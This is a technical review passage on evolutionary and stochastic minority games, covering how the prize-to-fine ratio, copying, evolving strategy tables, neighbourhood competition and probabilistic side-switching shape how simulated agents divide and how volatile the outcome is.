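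The reply also reports that the two sides became less equal in size as w grew, because agents who move further in one step cause larger swings. Below some value of R, even narrow draws under the periodic rule produced a single central peak. In very large populations, that value approaches 1 when agents draw from the whole range, but not when they draw from a narrow one.

Burgos and colleagues were therefore right that the strong central peak near R = 1 depends on how agents draw a new p. But at R = 0.8, gradual change left the population spread almost evenly and did not bring segregation back, so the U shape is no more general than the central peak.

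### Three groups of agents

Chen and colleagues explained both outcomes with the three-group game that the previous section used for equal prizes and fines, in which p can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The general version starts from the payoff of an agent who wins with probability τ:

Rτ − (1 − τ) = −(1 − R)/2 + (1 + R)·(τ − 1/2)

Let M be the number of cautious agents, E the number of extreme agents, and D the difference in size between the two extreme groups. The groups always choose opposite sides, so the cautious agents' coin tosses decide which one wins. The number of cautious agents on a given side has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of √M/2. The smaller extreme group therefore wins with probability

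1/2 + 1/2·erf(D/√(2M))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 at zero to 1 for large values. The larger group wins with the remaining probability. Because more extreme agents are in the larger group, the average payoff of an extreme agent is

−(1 − R)/2 − (1 + R)/2 · (D/E) · erf(D/√(2M))

A cautious agent's average payoff is

−(1 − R)/2 − (1 + R)/√(2πM) · e^(−D²/(2M))

Both kinds of agent lose (1 − R)/2 a round because fines are larger than prizes. Extreme agents have a further loss from the imbalance between their groups, and cautious agents have one from their market impact. The kind that loses less changes strategy less often and becomes more numerous.

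The size of the imbalance depends on how fast agents change strategy. An extreme agent lasts about 2|d|/(1 − R) rounds. It can reach the threshold only in a round that its group loses, which is about half of all rounds. In each round, the losing extreme group therefore loses about

δ = E(1 − R)/(2|d|)

members, and D moves by δ. The larger group is more likely to lose, so D follows a random walk that tends back towards zero. Chen and colleagues derived the stationary distribution of this walk:

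Q(D) ∝ exp(−(2/δ) ∫₀^D erf(n/√(2M)) dn)

Under this distribution, the average of D·erf(D/√(2M)) is exactly δ/2. An extreme agent therefore loses an average of (1 + R)·δ/(4E) to imbalance, which becomes (1 − R²)/(8|d|) after substituting for δ.

The number of agents has dropped out of this cost. If the population doubles, twice as many agents leave the losing group, and the imbalance costs each extreme agent as much as before. Market impact, by contrast, falls roughly as 1/√N. Small populations therefore segregate, because market impact is the larger cost, and large ones cluster. The two costs are equal when δ is of the order of √N, which gives a critical population size of

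N_c = [|d| / (A(1 − R))]²

where A is a constant of order one. At R = 1 the critical size is infinite, so a population of any size segregates. Some values for this formula are:

| R | d | Rounds between changes, 2\|d\|/(1 − R) | N_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | 16 | 64/A² |
| 0.9 | −4 | 80 | 1,600/A² |
| 0.971 | −4 | 276 | 19,000/A² |
| 0.992 | −4 | 1,000 | 250,000/A² |
| 0.971 | −16 | 1,103 | 304,000/A² |

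### How well the formula fits

Chen and colleagues simulated the full game with R = 0.971 and d = −4 for six population sizes from 101 to 10,001. As N grew, the composition went from a U shape through an M shape to a single central peak. They took the critical size, N_c, to be the one at which the follow probabilities are spread as widely as in an even distribution. A population of 10,001 clusters, so N_c must be below 10,001 and A must be above about 1.4. If A = 2, for example, N_c would be about 4,800.

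The derivation does not give such a value. If one third of the agents are in each group, equating the two costs as written gives an A of about 0.3 and a critical size of about 250,000. The theory therefore explains how N_c varies with d and R, but A has to come from simulations. A may not be quite constant either. If the M shape that Hod and Nakar found at R = 0.992 marks the change for 10,001 agents, A would have to be about 5 in that case.

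One reason for the gap is that δ is an average, while agents change strategy in bursts. In the three-group game, all members of an extreme group win and lose together. If they have just won two rounds, a single loss brings none of them to the threshold. Many rounds pass without any change, and then many agents leave at once, which upsets the balance more than gradual departures would.

Chen, Wang and Yuan, in *Theory of the Three-Group Evolutionary Minority Game*, calculated how often a losing group actually loses members. Let Δ be the gap between the lowest score in the group and the threshold. It shrinks by 1 when the group loses and grows by R when it wins, and it cannot exceed |d|, because new members keep arriving with a score of zero. The probability of a gap Δ is then proportional to

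e^(−λΔ) − e^(−λ|d|), with λ = 2(1 − R)/(1 + R²)

A loss leads to changes only if the gap is less than 1. With R = 0.971 and d = −4, the probability z of such a gap is about 0.44. If each of the three groups has 3,333 members, about 55 agents leave the losing group in 44 per cent of its losing rounds and none leave in the rest, an average of 24 per round. The effective step is therefore δ/z instead of δ, which multiplies the critical size by z², reducing it to about a fifth.

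For very patient agents, with |d| well above 2/(1 − R), z is close to 1 − R. The two factors of 1 − R then cancel, and N_c grows as d² for any R. Simulations of the three-group game showed this change at about |d| = 2/(1 − R), as predicted. The correction does not apply to the original game, where agents with intermediate values of p win and lose at different times and their scores leave no such gap. The formula with (1 − R)² fitted simulations of that game over a wide range of R.

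The theory also explains most of the dispute over updating rules. With a narrow mutation width, each round shifts the balance less, so extreme agents lose less from imbalance. The periodic rule sends some agents directly from one extreme group to the other, which increases the shift and favours clustering.

### Patience

For a fixed population, the same formula gives a critical threshold:

|d_c| = A(1 − R)√N

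The population clusters when |d|, the number of points agents lose before changing strategy, is below a critical value |d_c|, and segregates when it is above. For 10,001 agents with R = 0.971, |d_c| is about 2.9A. With A = 2, the population would therefore cluster if agents changed strategy after losing four points and segregate if they changed after losing ten, even with the same prizes and fines. Hod's critical values of R do not depend on d, unless d affects the size of the swings. Chen and colleagues found the change by varying d in simulations with seven values of R from 0.5 to 0.975, which is good evidence that d matters separately from R.

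Agents in the model can't sense hard times or copy the majority, although Hod and Nakar had compared the low-R population to people who become confused and indecisive in hard times and want to do the same as everyone else. R changes how quickly agents use up their points but, as Metzler and Horn point out, not who wins or which division of the population is best. Chen and colleagues accordingly attribute the clustering to rapid adaptation.

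Agents can cluster even when prizes and fines are equal, if they react too quickly. In *Evolutionary Minority Game*, subtitled *The Roles of Response Time and Mutation Threshold*, Hod and Nakar replaced the total score with a moving average of recent payoffs:

new average = (T − 1)/T · old average + 1/T · latest payoff

The response time T is roughly the number of rounds an agent remembers. An agent changes p when its average falls below a threshold, then waits T rounds before considering another change. A threshold of −0.2, for example, means an agent tolerates losing up to 60 per cent of recent rounds.

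With 10,001 agents and T = 25, nervous agents, who change after small losses, clustered around 1/2. Agents with intermediate patience segregated. The most patient agents formed a W shape, with peaks at 0, 1/2 and 1, which occasionally gave way briefly to a single central peak. Nervous populations divided less evenly than coin tossers, and fairly patient ones did best. When each agent had its own threshold and response time, those who tolerated the most losses won most often, as did those with very short response times, who won more than half their rounds.

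These results limit the 1999 claim that an agent must behave in an extreme way to succeed. An agent that always kept p = 0 would still win half its rounds at any R, but the rules make it change strategy during a bad spell, so it misses the good spell that follows. Extreme strategies do better in small populations, among patient agents, and when the reward for a win is at least as large as the penalty for a loss. In large populations whose agents change quickly, agents with p = 1/2 keep their strategy longer, although they too win less than half the time.

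### Populations that stop changing

The prize-to-fine ratio sets how often an agent must win to keep its strategy. Moving the winning cutoff away from half the population has a similar effect, because it lets more than half the agents win. If the cutoff is far enough from one half, all agents can win often enough to keep their strategies, and the mix of strategies in the population stops changing.

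Johnson and colleagues found this in a bar with 1,001 customers, d = −4 and new values of p drawn from the whole range. As the capacity rose from 50 to 75 per cent of the population, both attendance and its fluctuations increased. At about 75 per cent, customers stopped changing strategy. Above that level, neither the average attendance nor its fluctuations changed, so any further seats stayed empty.

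The position of this break follows from the rules. In the frozen state the bar is never crowded, so the prediction is always to go, and an agent with follow probability p wins a fraction p of its rounds. Agents with p below 1/2 lose points and redraw until they land above 1/2. If they end up evenly spread between 1/2 and 1, the average p is 0.75, so the state can last only if the bar has room for three quarters of the agents. Johnson and colleagues note that the exact position of the break depends on the mutation width.

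Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo, in *Quenching and Annealing in the Minority Game*, found the break at 77 per cent for 101 agents who started with evenly spread values. They prefer the term quenching because the final composition depends on where the population started. With 75 seats for 101 agents, if everyone starts with a 0.7 probability of going, about 71 come on average, each agent wins about 62 per cent of the time, and nobody changes. If everyone starts at 0.4, they all lose points and move up until they are past 1/2. If everyone starts at 0.9, the bar is nearly always too full, and agents keep changing until most of them almost always go, a smaller group almost never goes, and attendance matches the number of seats.

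The points that agents have saved keep the population frozen. In a bar with 85 seats for 101 agents, Burgos and colleagues repeatedly deleted all points. After about 40 deletions, the population no longer froze and attendance had risen to the number of seats.

Separate accounts for going out and staying home also prevent freezing. Suppose Ben goes out on the first of two uncrowded nights and stays home on the second. In the usual game he gains one point and loses one, so he has no reason to change. With two accounts, the point he gained for going out doesn't offset the one he lost for staying home. If he keeps staying home on uncrowded nights, his account for staying home reaches the threshold and he changes strategy, however well he does on the nights he goes out.

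A larger prize moves the break closer to one half, because agents then need fewer wins to keep their scores from falling. In the frozen state, an agent's chance of winning must be at least 1/(1 + R), the same condition as for the prize-to-fine ratio. Burgos and colleagues mapped the break for many combinations of cutoff and R. At a cutoff of one half, an R slightly above 1 gave almost complete segregation, and a larger R froze the population close to its starting composition.

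For moderately uneven cutoffs, agents still change strategy, but the shared record of past winners now matters. In *Memory and self-induced shocks in an evolutionary population competing for limited resources*, Kay and Johnson compared the game with a version without the record, in which p is the chance of going. If the bar has room for 60 per cent of 501 agents, the population in that version can settle at an average p of 0.6, and about 100 more agents go than stay home. All who go win, so the population gains about 100 points a round.

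With a record, the prediction is "go" in only three quarters of the rounds. In the remaining quarter, the 60 per cent who follow it stay home and lose, a third of the seats are empty, and the population as a whole loses about 100 points a round. The average gain is 0.75·100 − 0.25·100, or about 50 points a round, half of what the same agents could earn without the record.

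## Copying successful players and evolving strategy tables, 1997–2005

In the evolutionary minority game, an agent that loses too many points draws a new follow probability, either near its old one or anywhere between 0 and 1, without learning from more successful agents. Researchers also tried rules under which a failing agent copies another player, draws new strategy tables or rearranges its own. Depending on the rule, volatility can fall to about a fiftieth of its level when agents choose by coin flip, or rise far above that level.

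### Cloning the best player

Challet and Zhang tried selection in their 1997 paper. From time to time they replaced the worst player with a clone of the best. Each clone had the same strategy tables as the best player, except for one that was replaced with a new random table, and all its scores started at zero. The swings in attendance shrank and then levelled off. The average player won more often, but the two sides never became as equal as they could be.

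Without the new tables, the descendants of one player eventually take over the population, causing what Challet and Zhang call "tremendous waste". Clones hold identical tables, so two clones with the same scores keep choosing the same side, except when a coin toss breaks a tie. If all 101 players chose the same side, nobody would win and volatility would be 101.

Challet and Zhang also let memory evolve. Every player started with a memory of two rounds, and a clone occasionally remembered one round more or less than its parent. Average memory rose and then levelled off with both 101 and 1001 players. The larger population took longer to level off and ended with longer memories. In Challet and Zhang's *On the Minority Game*, players' lifetimes under selection follow a power law with exponent −2, so a lifetime twice as long is a quarter as common.

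### New tables for the poorest agents

In *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space*, Li, Riolo and Savit ranked the agents by wins after every generation of 10,000 rounds. They picked half of the worst-performing 20 per cent at random and gave each two new random tables with the same memory length, rather than copies of successful agents' tables. The other agents kept their tables and scores. Most games ran for 200 generations or more.

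With 101 agents, volatility was again lowest at a memory of five rounds, but it was now about 0.1, or about 49 winners in an average round, compared with 46 or 47 if agents tossed coins. Li and colleagues also reported a nearly tenfold improvement over fixed tables. An improvement that large cannot hold in large populations, because the exact solution already gives fixed tables a volatility of 0.11 at the critical α.

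The gain is much larger at short memories, where agents with fixed tables herd. In a game with a memory of three rounds, volatility fell to the coin-flip benchmark after about 40 generations and ended near 0.2. The winning side still tended to reverse when a history came up again, but fewer agents joined the crowd.

At this memory length, an agent's two tables have eight rows each and at first differ in four rows on average. As in the game with fixed tables, agents with very different tables do worst, so selection removes them. After 40 generations, the tables differed in only 2.75 rows on average. About 66 of the 101 agents then have no choice after a given history, because both of their tables pick the same side. Suppose 29 of them must choose side 0 and 37 must choose side 1, which is a typical imbalance.

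The first time the history comes up, the other 35 agents split about evenly. Side 0 gets 46 agents and wins, with a net vote of 9. The next time, only about 22 of the 35 choose side 0. All of them would if their scores were otherwise level, but results after other histories have changed how some of them rank their strategies. Side 0 then has 51 agents to side 1's 50, a net vote of 1. The average of A² over the two rounds is (81 + 1)/2 = 41, which gives a volatility of about 0.4. The rest of the fall to 0.2 came from selection for agents whose choices differ most from everyone else's.

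Replacing more agents at a time generally raised volatility, though it made almost no difference at a memory of five rounds. Evolution barely helped at very long memories, and volatility was about 0.92 at a memory of 13 rounds. Evolution didn't help at all when each agent had only one table. Li and colleagues reason that swapping one random table for another puts no real selective pressure on agents that cannot also choose between tables.

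### Short memories win

In Li, Riolo and Savit's *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, the new tables could have any memory length from 1 to 16 rounds. Most agents ended up with memories shorter than the length that works best when everyone has the same memory, and these agents were the richest. Average wealth was nearly constant for memories up to about one round below that length, and agents with longer memories earned roughly what coin tossers earn.

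For 101 agents, the threshold is about four rounds. Tables with memories of one to four rounds have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 rows in total, close to the 32 rows of a table with a memory of five. Together, the agents therefore respond to about as many cases as they would if they all had the best shared memory length. There are many more ways to spread agents over several short memories than to give them all the same one, so random replacement is more likely to produce a mixture.

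Volatility again fell to about 0.1 when Li and colleagues replaced half of the poorest 10 per cent, but it stayed higher when they replaced more, because some newcomers always had memories too long to be useful. If a tenth of the population chooses at random, with a volatility of 1, and the rest have a volatility of 0.1, the total is 0.9·0.1 + 0.1·1 = 0.19.

Li and colleagues accept Challet and Zhang's simulations but think the conclusion that longer memory always helps is too general. The two results are closer than they look, because Challet and Zhang's players had five tables each, which moves the best shared memory for 101 players to between seven and eight rounds. The players also started with memories well below that length, and their memories stopped growing.

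### Recombining one's own tables

In *Searching good strategies in adaptive minority games*, Sysi-Aho, Chakraborti and Kaski had the worst performers build new strategy tables from their old ones. An agent cuts two of its tables at the same row and swaps the lower parts. For example, 0110 and 1011, cut in the middle, become 0111 and 1010.

In games with 801 agents, 16 tables each and a memory of six rounds, the worst-performing 40 per cent of agents combined two of their tables into two new ones every 40 rounds. When the new tables replaced the two they were made from, fluctuations soon fell to less than half their starting level and stayed there. Fluctuations fell furthest and fastest when agents combined their two best tables, kept those two, and replaced their two worst with the new ones. The number of winners then came close to the maximum possible, and in some runs the fluctuations disappeared.

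Under this rule an agent's tables become almost identical, so it ends up with a single way of playing. This agrees with the statistical physics of the game, in which noise is lowest when each agent keeps to one table. Sysi-Aho and colleagues also let six of 801 agents adapt while the rest kept their tables. The six, some of which had been among the worst players, soon outperformed all the others.

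*Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents in Minority Games* (2011) describes agents whose learning settings evolve. Learning rules that do better when everyone uses them can lose out to other rules in a mixed population.

### Copying a follow probability

Metzler and Horn brought copying into the evolutionary game. Let r(p) be the chance that an agent with follow probability p fails in a given round, and r̄ the average of r over the population. If failing agents draw a new p from the whole range, the composition changes as

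dP/dt = r̄ − r(p)·P(p)

Newcomers arrive at every p at the same rate r̄, however badly agents do there. The composition settles when P(p) is proportional to 1/r(p), the average lifespan, as in the earlier theory. If each failing agent instead copies the p of another agent picked at random, newcomers arrive in proportion to the agents already there:

dP/dt = (r̄ − r(p))·P(p)

With copying, a strategy spreads only if it fails less often than average. Suppose extreme agents fail in 1 per cent of rounds and cautious ones in 2 per cent. If failed agents draw new strategies at random, with either kind equally likely, a third of the population stays cautious. If they copy instead, the ratio of cautious to extreme agents shrinks by about 1 per cent a round. Starting from equal numbers, fewer than one agent in 100 is cautious after 500 rounds.

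With copying alone, a finite population ends up with whichever few values of p happen to survive, because a value that dies out can never return. Metzler and Horn therefore added a small random change to each copy, typically about 0.01. With 501 agents and a failure threshold of −10, nearly everyone gathered close to p = 0 or p = 1, and volatility was about 0.021, compared with 0.31 without copying. On average, about 249 agents won each round, compared with 245 or 246 without copying and 242 when agents tossed coins.

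Metzler and Horn found that a smaller prize for winning widened the peaks and raised volatility somewhat but did not destroy segregation. They do not give the prizes they tried. Chen and colleagues' formula, with its constant set to 2, predicts that a population of this size and patience would segregate even without copying unless the prize-to-fine ratio fell below about 0.78. Only tests below that ratio could show that copying prevents clustering.

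Copying also worked in a game with three options, where the least crowded option wins. Metzler and Horn measured specialisation by the sum of an agent's squared choice probabilities. This sum is 1/3 for an agent with no preference and 1 for an agent that always makes the same choice. Random replacement raised the average only from 0.50 to 0.54, while copying brought it close to 1.

### When imitation hurts

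Imitation works here, even though the game rewards being different, because agents copy a lasting preference and both preferences survive in the population. If 300 of 501 agents always follow the prediction and 201 always oppose it, the net vote is 99 and volatility is nearly 20. The 300 lose every round, and each one that fails has a 40 per cent chance of copying one of the 201, so the groups become closer in size. If all 501 always followed the prediction (p = 1), they would have no different agent to copy, and only the small random changes could slowly separate them.

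Copying another player's choice in the current round has a different effect, because it makes two agents vote together. In Slanina's *Harms and benefits from social imitation*, 1001 agents with two strategy tables each stand in a line. Some copy their left-hand neighbour's choice whenever that neighbour is richer, and pay a small share of their winnings for it. With short memories, volatility fell as more agents were willing to imitate, then rose again past a certain level. With a memory of seven rounds, volatility was higher when everyone was willing to imitate than when nobody was.

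A rough calculation explains the best level of imitation. If the agents form groups of g members who always vote together, they act like N/g players whose votes each count g times, and volatility is g times what it would be among that many separate players. With a memory of six rounds, groups of five turn 1001 agents into about 200 players, which brings α to about 0.32, near the critical value. Volatility is then about 5·0.11, or 0.6. Groups of 100 leave only ten players, who coordinate little better than if they chose at random, so volatility is more than 70. With a longer memory, α is already higher, so smaller groups are enough to bring it near the critical value. This agrees with Slanina's finding that the best level of imitation is lower at longer memories.

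In *Minority game with local interactions due to the presence of herding behavior*, Cajueiro and De Camargo let agents on several kinds of network imitate neighbours they believed to be better informed. The population coordinated less well than in the standard game.

### Winning among one's neighbours

Agents can also benefit from their neighbours without copying them. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo, in *The Evolutionary Minority Game with Local Coordination*, placed agents on a ring, on a grid whose opposite edges join, or on a random network. An agent wins if it is in the minority of its own neighbourhood, which includes itself. It changes its p in small steps after losing, as in the original game.

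Suppose Ann, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve sit in a ring, choose sides 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and look only at their neighbours. Ben, Carla and Dev each differ from both neighbours and win. Ann and Eve are neighbours who chose the same side, so they lose. Carla would have lost the ordinary game, because three of the five players chose side 0. Everyone could win in a ring with an even number of players if the sides alternated, but an odd ring always has at least two neighbours on the same side.

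Although no agent was aiming at an even split of the whole population, it divided more evenly than in the ordinary game. Volatility was typically about 0.25, half the 0.5 that Burgos and colleagues found when everyone competes with everyone. Almost no agents remained near p = 1/2. Results were best for very small neighbourhoods and for those that left out only two agents. At intermediate sizes, most neighbourhoods soon had a clear minority, whose members accumulated points and stopped changing strategy. Volatility on the ring and the grid could then exceed that of the ordinary game, until Burgos and colleagues repeatedly reset all scores to zero.

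Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo's *Order and disorder in the Local Evolutionary Minority Game* describes the patterns behind these results. On a ring, blocks of agents with opposite preferences alternate, each about a third as long as the neighbourhood. On grids, the preferences form stripes or checkerboards, and the agents who keep losing sit mostly where two patterns meet. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo compare this to an antiferromagnet, a material in which neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions. An agent whose neighbours both prefer side 1 has a lasting reason to prefer side 0. In the ordinary game, an agent's position gives it no such reason, and the order disappears.

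### Sides with unequal payoffs

Dindo (2005), in *A tractable evolutionary model for the Minority Game with asymmetric payoffs*, replaced individual agents with the share x of a very large population on side 1. Agents move towards a side if it has paid well and if many others already use it:

next x = x·u₁ / (x·u₁ + (1 − x)·u₀)

Here u₁ and u₀ are weighted averages of each side's past payoffs. The payoff for a side is s when it is in the minority and f when it is in the majority. The change between the two is smooth, with steepness γ. As γ grows, the payoff approaches the abrupt rule of the original game.

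If only the last payoff counts, a small deviation of x from one half is multiplied each round by

1 − γ·(s − f) / (2(s + f))

With s = 3 and f = 1 this is 1 − γ/4. At γ = 6, a share of 0.52 goes to 0.49 and then 0.505, and the fluctuation dies out. At γ = 10, the same share goes to 0.47 and then 0.545. The even split is stable only for γ below 8, so it is never stable under the abrupt rule. When it is unstable, the population moves back and forth, for example between 63 and 37 per cent on side 1. These shares do not depend on the number of agents, so volatility grows in proportion to the population, from about 7 for 101 agents to about 72 for 1001.

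Dindo then made side 0 less risky by bringing its two payoffs closer together. In the extreme case its payoff is always 2, like staying home in Arthur's bar problem. The even split is still the equilibrium and is stable up to γ = 16. But with a steep payoff rule, even a modest difference in risk made the shares move chaotically, without settling into a cycle.

The riskier side also had a higher average payoff over time. This follows from the updating rule, which multiplies the ratio of agents on the two sides by the ratio of their payoffs each round. For the shares to keep fluctuating without one side taking over, these changes must cancel in the long run. If side 0 always yields 2, side 1 must yield 3 in about 63 per cent of rounds and 1 in the rest, since 3^0.63 is about 2. Its average payoff is then about 2.26.

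In *A class of evolutionary models for participation games with negative feedback*, Dindo and Tuinstra (2010) extended the approach to a broad family of imitation rules. They report in the version published in 2011 that adding players or speeding up adjustment typically makes the equilibrium unstable, whichever rule the agents use.

The table below compares the rules, with volatility scaled so that coin tossing equals 1. Because the studies used different populations and memories, small differences in the last column mean little.

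| Source of the new strategy | Resulting composition | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Own old p with a random change, or a random p | Peaks at 0 and 1, some agents at every p | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Another agent's p with a small change | Nearly all agents close to 0 or 1 | 0.02 |
| Own old p with a small change, scored against neighbours | Alternating blocks, almost nobody near 1/2 | About 0.25 |
| Exact clone of the best player | Everyone holds the same tables | Very high |
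| Clone of the best player with one new table | Varied tables | Falls, then levels off |
| New random tables, same memory | At short memories, each agent's tables become more alike | About 0.1 at best |
| New random tables, any memory | Mostly short memories | About 0.1 at best |
| Own best tables recombined, worst discarded | Each agent's tables almost identical | Close to the minimum, 1/N |
| Richer neighbour's current choice | Groups that vote together | Lower with some imitation, higher with too much |
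| Side that is popular and has paid well, abrupt payoffs | Shares never settle | Grows in proportion to N |

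## Losers who switch sides with a small probability, 2000–2026

In all the games so far, agents carry something from round to round, such as a score, a strategy table or a follow probability. *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game* (Reents, Metzler and Kinzel, 2000) removed all of these. An agent who has just won repeats its choice, and one who has just lost switches sides with probability λ. Agents need to know only whether they won. If λ is small enough for the size of the population, the two sides still end up within a few agents of an even split.

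### One distribution from any start

The current split determines how many agents lose, and each loser decides independently whether to switch sides. The probability of each possible next split therefore depends only on the current one, which makes the game a Markov chain.

When λ is between 0 and 1, any split can lead to any other in two rounds. All the losers might switch at once, which puts everyone on the same side, and any number of agents might then switch back. Two populations with different starting splits therefore have some chance of reaching the same split two rounds later, after which future splits have the same probabilities for both. Over many rounds, a population approaches the same stationary distribution whatever its starting split.

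Three agents are few enough to work this out by hand. In a 3–0 round everyone loses. The next round is 3–0 again if nobody moves or if all three do, so the population leaves this state with probability 3λ(1 − λ). In a 2–1 round there are two losers, and the next round is 3–0 only if both of them join the winner, which has probability λ². Let q be the long-run share of 3–0 rounds. In the stationary state the flows in and out are equal:

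q·3λ(1 − λ) = (1 − q)·λ²

When three players each switch sides with probability λ after losing, the long-run share of rounds that end 3–0 is q = λ/(3 − 2λ). At λ = 0.5, q is 0.25, the same as if the players tossed coins, and volatility is 1. At λ = 0.1, q falls to 0.036 and volatility to 0.43, compared with a minimum possible volatility of 0.33.

With three agents and a switching probability of λ = 0.1, the gap between the chance of a 3–0 round and its long-run value of 3.6 per cent shrinks by 28 per cent each round. If all three agents start on the same side, the chance is 73 per cent in the next round, 7 per cent after ten rounds and 3.7 per cent after twenty. If they start at 2–1, it rises from zero towards 3.6 per cent.

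### Few movers or many

In larger populations, the result depends on x, the average number of agents who switch sides per round. About half the agents lose, so the probability that a loser switches is λ = 2x/N. Let the excess Δ be the maximum possible number of winners minus the actual number. With 101 agents, Δ is 0 in a 51–50 split and 1 in a 52–49 split, so the difference between the two sides is |A| = 2Δ + 1.

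Reents and colleagues solved the chain for large N with x held fixed. The average of Δ is x/2, and the average of Δ(Δ − 1) is x²/3. A Poisson variable, which counts rare independent events, has the same averages if its mean is itself equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and x. Putting these averages into (2Δ + 1)² gives

σ² = 1 + 4x + 4x²/3

With one mover per round, the imbalance between the two sides does not depend on the population size N. A million agents split evenly to within the same few agents as a thousand do.

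If λ stays fixed while the population grows, the losers overshoot. Take 101 agents with λ = 0.5 and a 51–50 split. About 25 of the 51 losers move, and the next split is about 26–75. Then about 37 of the 75 move back. After a few rounds, the sides swap places every time, at about 67 to 34. For the sides to swap, |A| agents must move, so λ(N + |A|)/2 = |A|, which gives |A| = λN/(2 − λ). With the random variation around this value included, Reents and colleagues obtain

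σ² = N·[Nλ² + 4(1 − λ)] / (2 − λ)²

The first term grows as N². For 101 agents, the first formula gives the top three rows of this table and the second gives the bottom two:

| λ | Movers per round | σ² | Volatility | Winners per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.014 | 49.95 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.063 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 54 | 0.54 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 1,223 | 12 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 67 | 4,590 | 45 | 17 |

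With 101 agents, coin tossing gives 46 winners, and by the first formula, agents who switch after losing do better when λ is below about 0.14. At λ = 0.5, three agents do as well as coin tossers, but 101 agents have 12 times the volatility of coin tossers, and 1,001 agents have 112 times. The change from better to worse than coin tossing comes at λ of the order of 1/√N. There σ² is proportional to N, as with coin tossers, but the winning side still tends to alternate.

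In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation*, Metzler (2002) explains that a longer memory does not change the average loss under this rule. Each agent has one strategy table and, after losing, changes the entry it just used with probability λ. Each history therefore has its own Markov chain, which advances only when that history recurs. Unlike in the game with fixed tables, no agents freeze, because they can all change their tables.

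Metzler also mixed in agents who choose at random. For large populations with a fixed x, their effect depends on their number, not their share of the population. Sometimes the random agents put the side chosen by a narrow majority of the others in the overall minority, so most of the others win. The random agents do worse than they would if everybody chose at random, but better than they would playing only among themselves.

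### The price of a small probability

A small λ makes the two sides nearly equal, but the population takes a long time to get there. While side 1 has the majority, the number of agents on it is multiplied by 1 − λ each round on average. If everyone starts on side 1, that number takes about 0.69/λ rounds to halve. If λ is set so that one agent switches per round on average when the sides are nearly equal, halving takes about 35 rounds for 101 agents and 350,000 rounds for a million.

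If agents choose their first sides by coin toss, the population starts closer to an even split. The net vote is about 0.8√N at first and falls by 2x votes per round, so the population needs about 0.4√N/x rounds to even out. With x = 1 again, that is four rounds for 101 agents and 400 for a million.

An agent loses about half its rounds and switches sides with probability 2x/N after each loss, so it stays on one side for about N/x rounds on average. With 101 agents, that is about 100 rounds at x = 1 and 1,000 at x = 0.1.

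How much this affects their winnings depends on how often the winning side changes. Metzler calculated that the correlation between the winning sides in successive rounds is positive for small x, zero at x of about 1.1, and close to −1 for large x. So at x = 1, an agent who never moves wins and loses almost at random. At x = 0.1, the winning side changes only about once in 11 rounds, and between changes the same 50 agents win while the other 51 lose.

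Over 100 rounds at x = 0.1, the standard deviation of an agent's total payoff is about 31 points, compared with 10 if wins and losses were independent. These differences even out over thousands of rounds, but an agent who plays only 100 may be well ahead or well behind just because of where they started. The choice of λ is therefore a tradeoff between an even crowd and equal winnings over short periods.

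### Matching the move to the imbalance

Agents can avoid the slow start if they know how large the majority was. *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti, 2011) describes a game in which agents are told after every round how many chose each side. Winners stay, and losers switch with a probability λ chosen so that about Δ of them move, the number needed to even out the sides.

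Suppose that 101 agents split 55–46, so that Δ is 4. Each of the 55 losers then switches sides with a probability of about 0.076, so about four switch on average. If four or five switch, the next split is 51–50, which is as even as possible. The chance of this is more than one in three.

When the excess Δ is large, the number of movers typically misses the number needed for balance by about √Δ, which becomes the next excess. If two million agents choose their first sides by tossing coins, the excess is about 560 at first, then about 24, then 5, then 2. With a fixed λ and one mover per round, they would need more than 500 rounds. Squaring the population size N roughly squares the initial excess, which adds only one more round, so the time to settle grows as log log N.

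Dhar and colleagues set λ so that a loser gains nothing by deviating. Suppose Bob is one of 52 agents on the losing side, with 49 on the other. If he moves, he wins only if none of the other losers does. If he stays, he wins only if at least two others leave. In a large population, both chances are 32 per cent when 1.146 agents move on average. If that number were lower, Bob would do better to move, and if it were higher, he would do better to stay. For larger imbalances, the right number of movers approaches Δ + 1/6. Alice, on the winning side, has no reason to deviate either, because she wins 68 per cent of the time if she stays and only about 11 per cent if she moves. Each agent can work out these values alone, but the argument covers only the next round's payoff.

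The method fails at the best possible split. If 51 agents lose to 50 and nobody moves, the same 50 win forever. If the losers move with a small probability, each of them would rather stay and let somebody else move. Dhar and colleagues showed that no pair of small switching rates for winners and losers removes the incentive to deviate for both groups.

Dhar and colleagues propose an occasional reset, in which every agent, including the winners, switches sides with a small probability. In their simulations with 2,001 agents, about 32 switch at each reset under one setting. The sides then differ by several agents for a few rounds before the split is even again. Smaller resets leave fewer winning places unfilled but keep agents on the same side for longer. The agents could also agree to keep the even split for a fixed number of rounds before each reset. Over a long enough time, every agent would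 win equally often, but Dhar and colleagues accept that the model cannot settle how long to wait, which is a question of fairness.

### Guessing the size of the crowd

In the original game, agents learn which side won but not by how much. Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game*, asked how accurately agents must know the majority's excess. If they all overestimate it by half, one and a half times as many agents move as needed, so the excess halves each round and the majority changes sides. If they guess twice the true value, the two sides swap sizes each round. The population settles whenever the average guess is less than twice the true value, even if agents guess differently. If they guess three times the true value, a population of 101 ends up alternating between splits of 68–33 and 33–68.

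The agents don't even need to estimate the excess. They can act as if it were a number D that starts near the square root of half the population and shrinks on a fixed schedule. If D agents move, an excess of Δ becomes D − Δ, so two successive values average D/2, just as the excess averages x/2 when x agents move under the rule with a fixed λ. As D shrinks, the real excess shrinks too, and nearly vanishes after a number of rounds proportional to log N. If D shrinks too fast, agents stop moving before they have corrected the imbalance, and it becomes permanent.

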